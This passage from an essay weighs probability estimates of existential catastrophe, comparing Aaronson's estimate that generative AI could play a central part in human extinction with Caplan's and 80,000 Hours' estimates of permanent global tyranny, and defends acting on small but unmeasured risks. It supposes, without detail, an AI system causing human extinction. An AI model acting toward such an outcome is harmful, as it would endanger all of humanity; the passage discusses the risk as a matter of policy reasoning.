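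Even the larger probabilities are guesses. In his 2023 essay, Aaronson gave a roughly 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, but warned that such estimates may rest on "made-up numbers". On Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, and admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. An earlier edition of its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that most long-lasting regimes would still not last forever.

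A calculation that includes only one danger can also mislead. Aaronson thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, so stopping AI might cause as many expected deaths as it prevented. If Caplan is right about world government, an international ban on superintelligence could reduce the chance of extinction but increase the chance of permanent tyranny.

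These objections are strong against multiplying a one-in-a-billion chance by 625 quadrillion lives, but much weaker against someone who counts only people now alive and thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or more. A probability can be above zero even if nobody has measured it, and governments prepare for nuclear war without knowing how likely it is. Even if the true chance of extinction were only one-eighth of 1%, the AI would still be as great a threat as the imagined tyrant.
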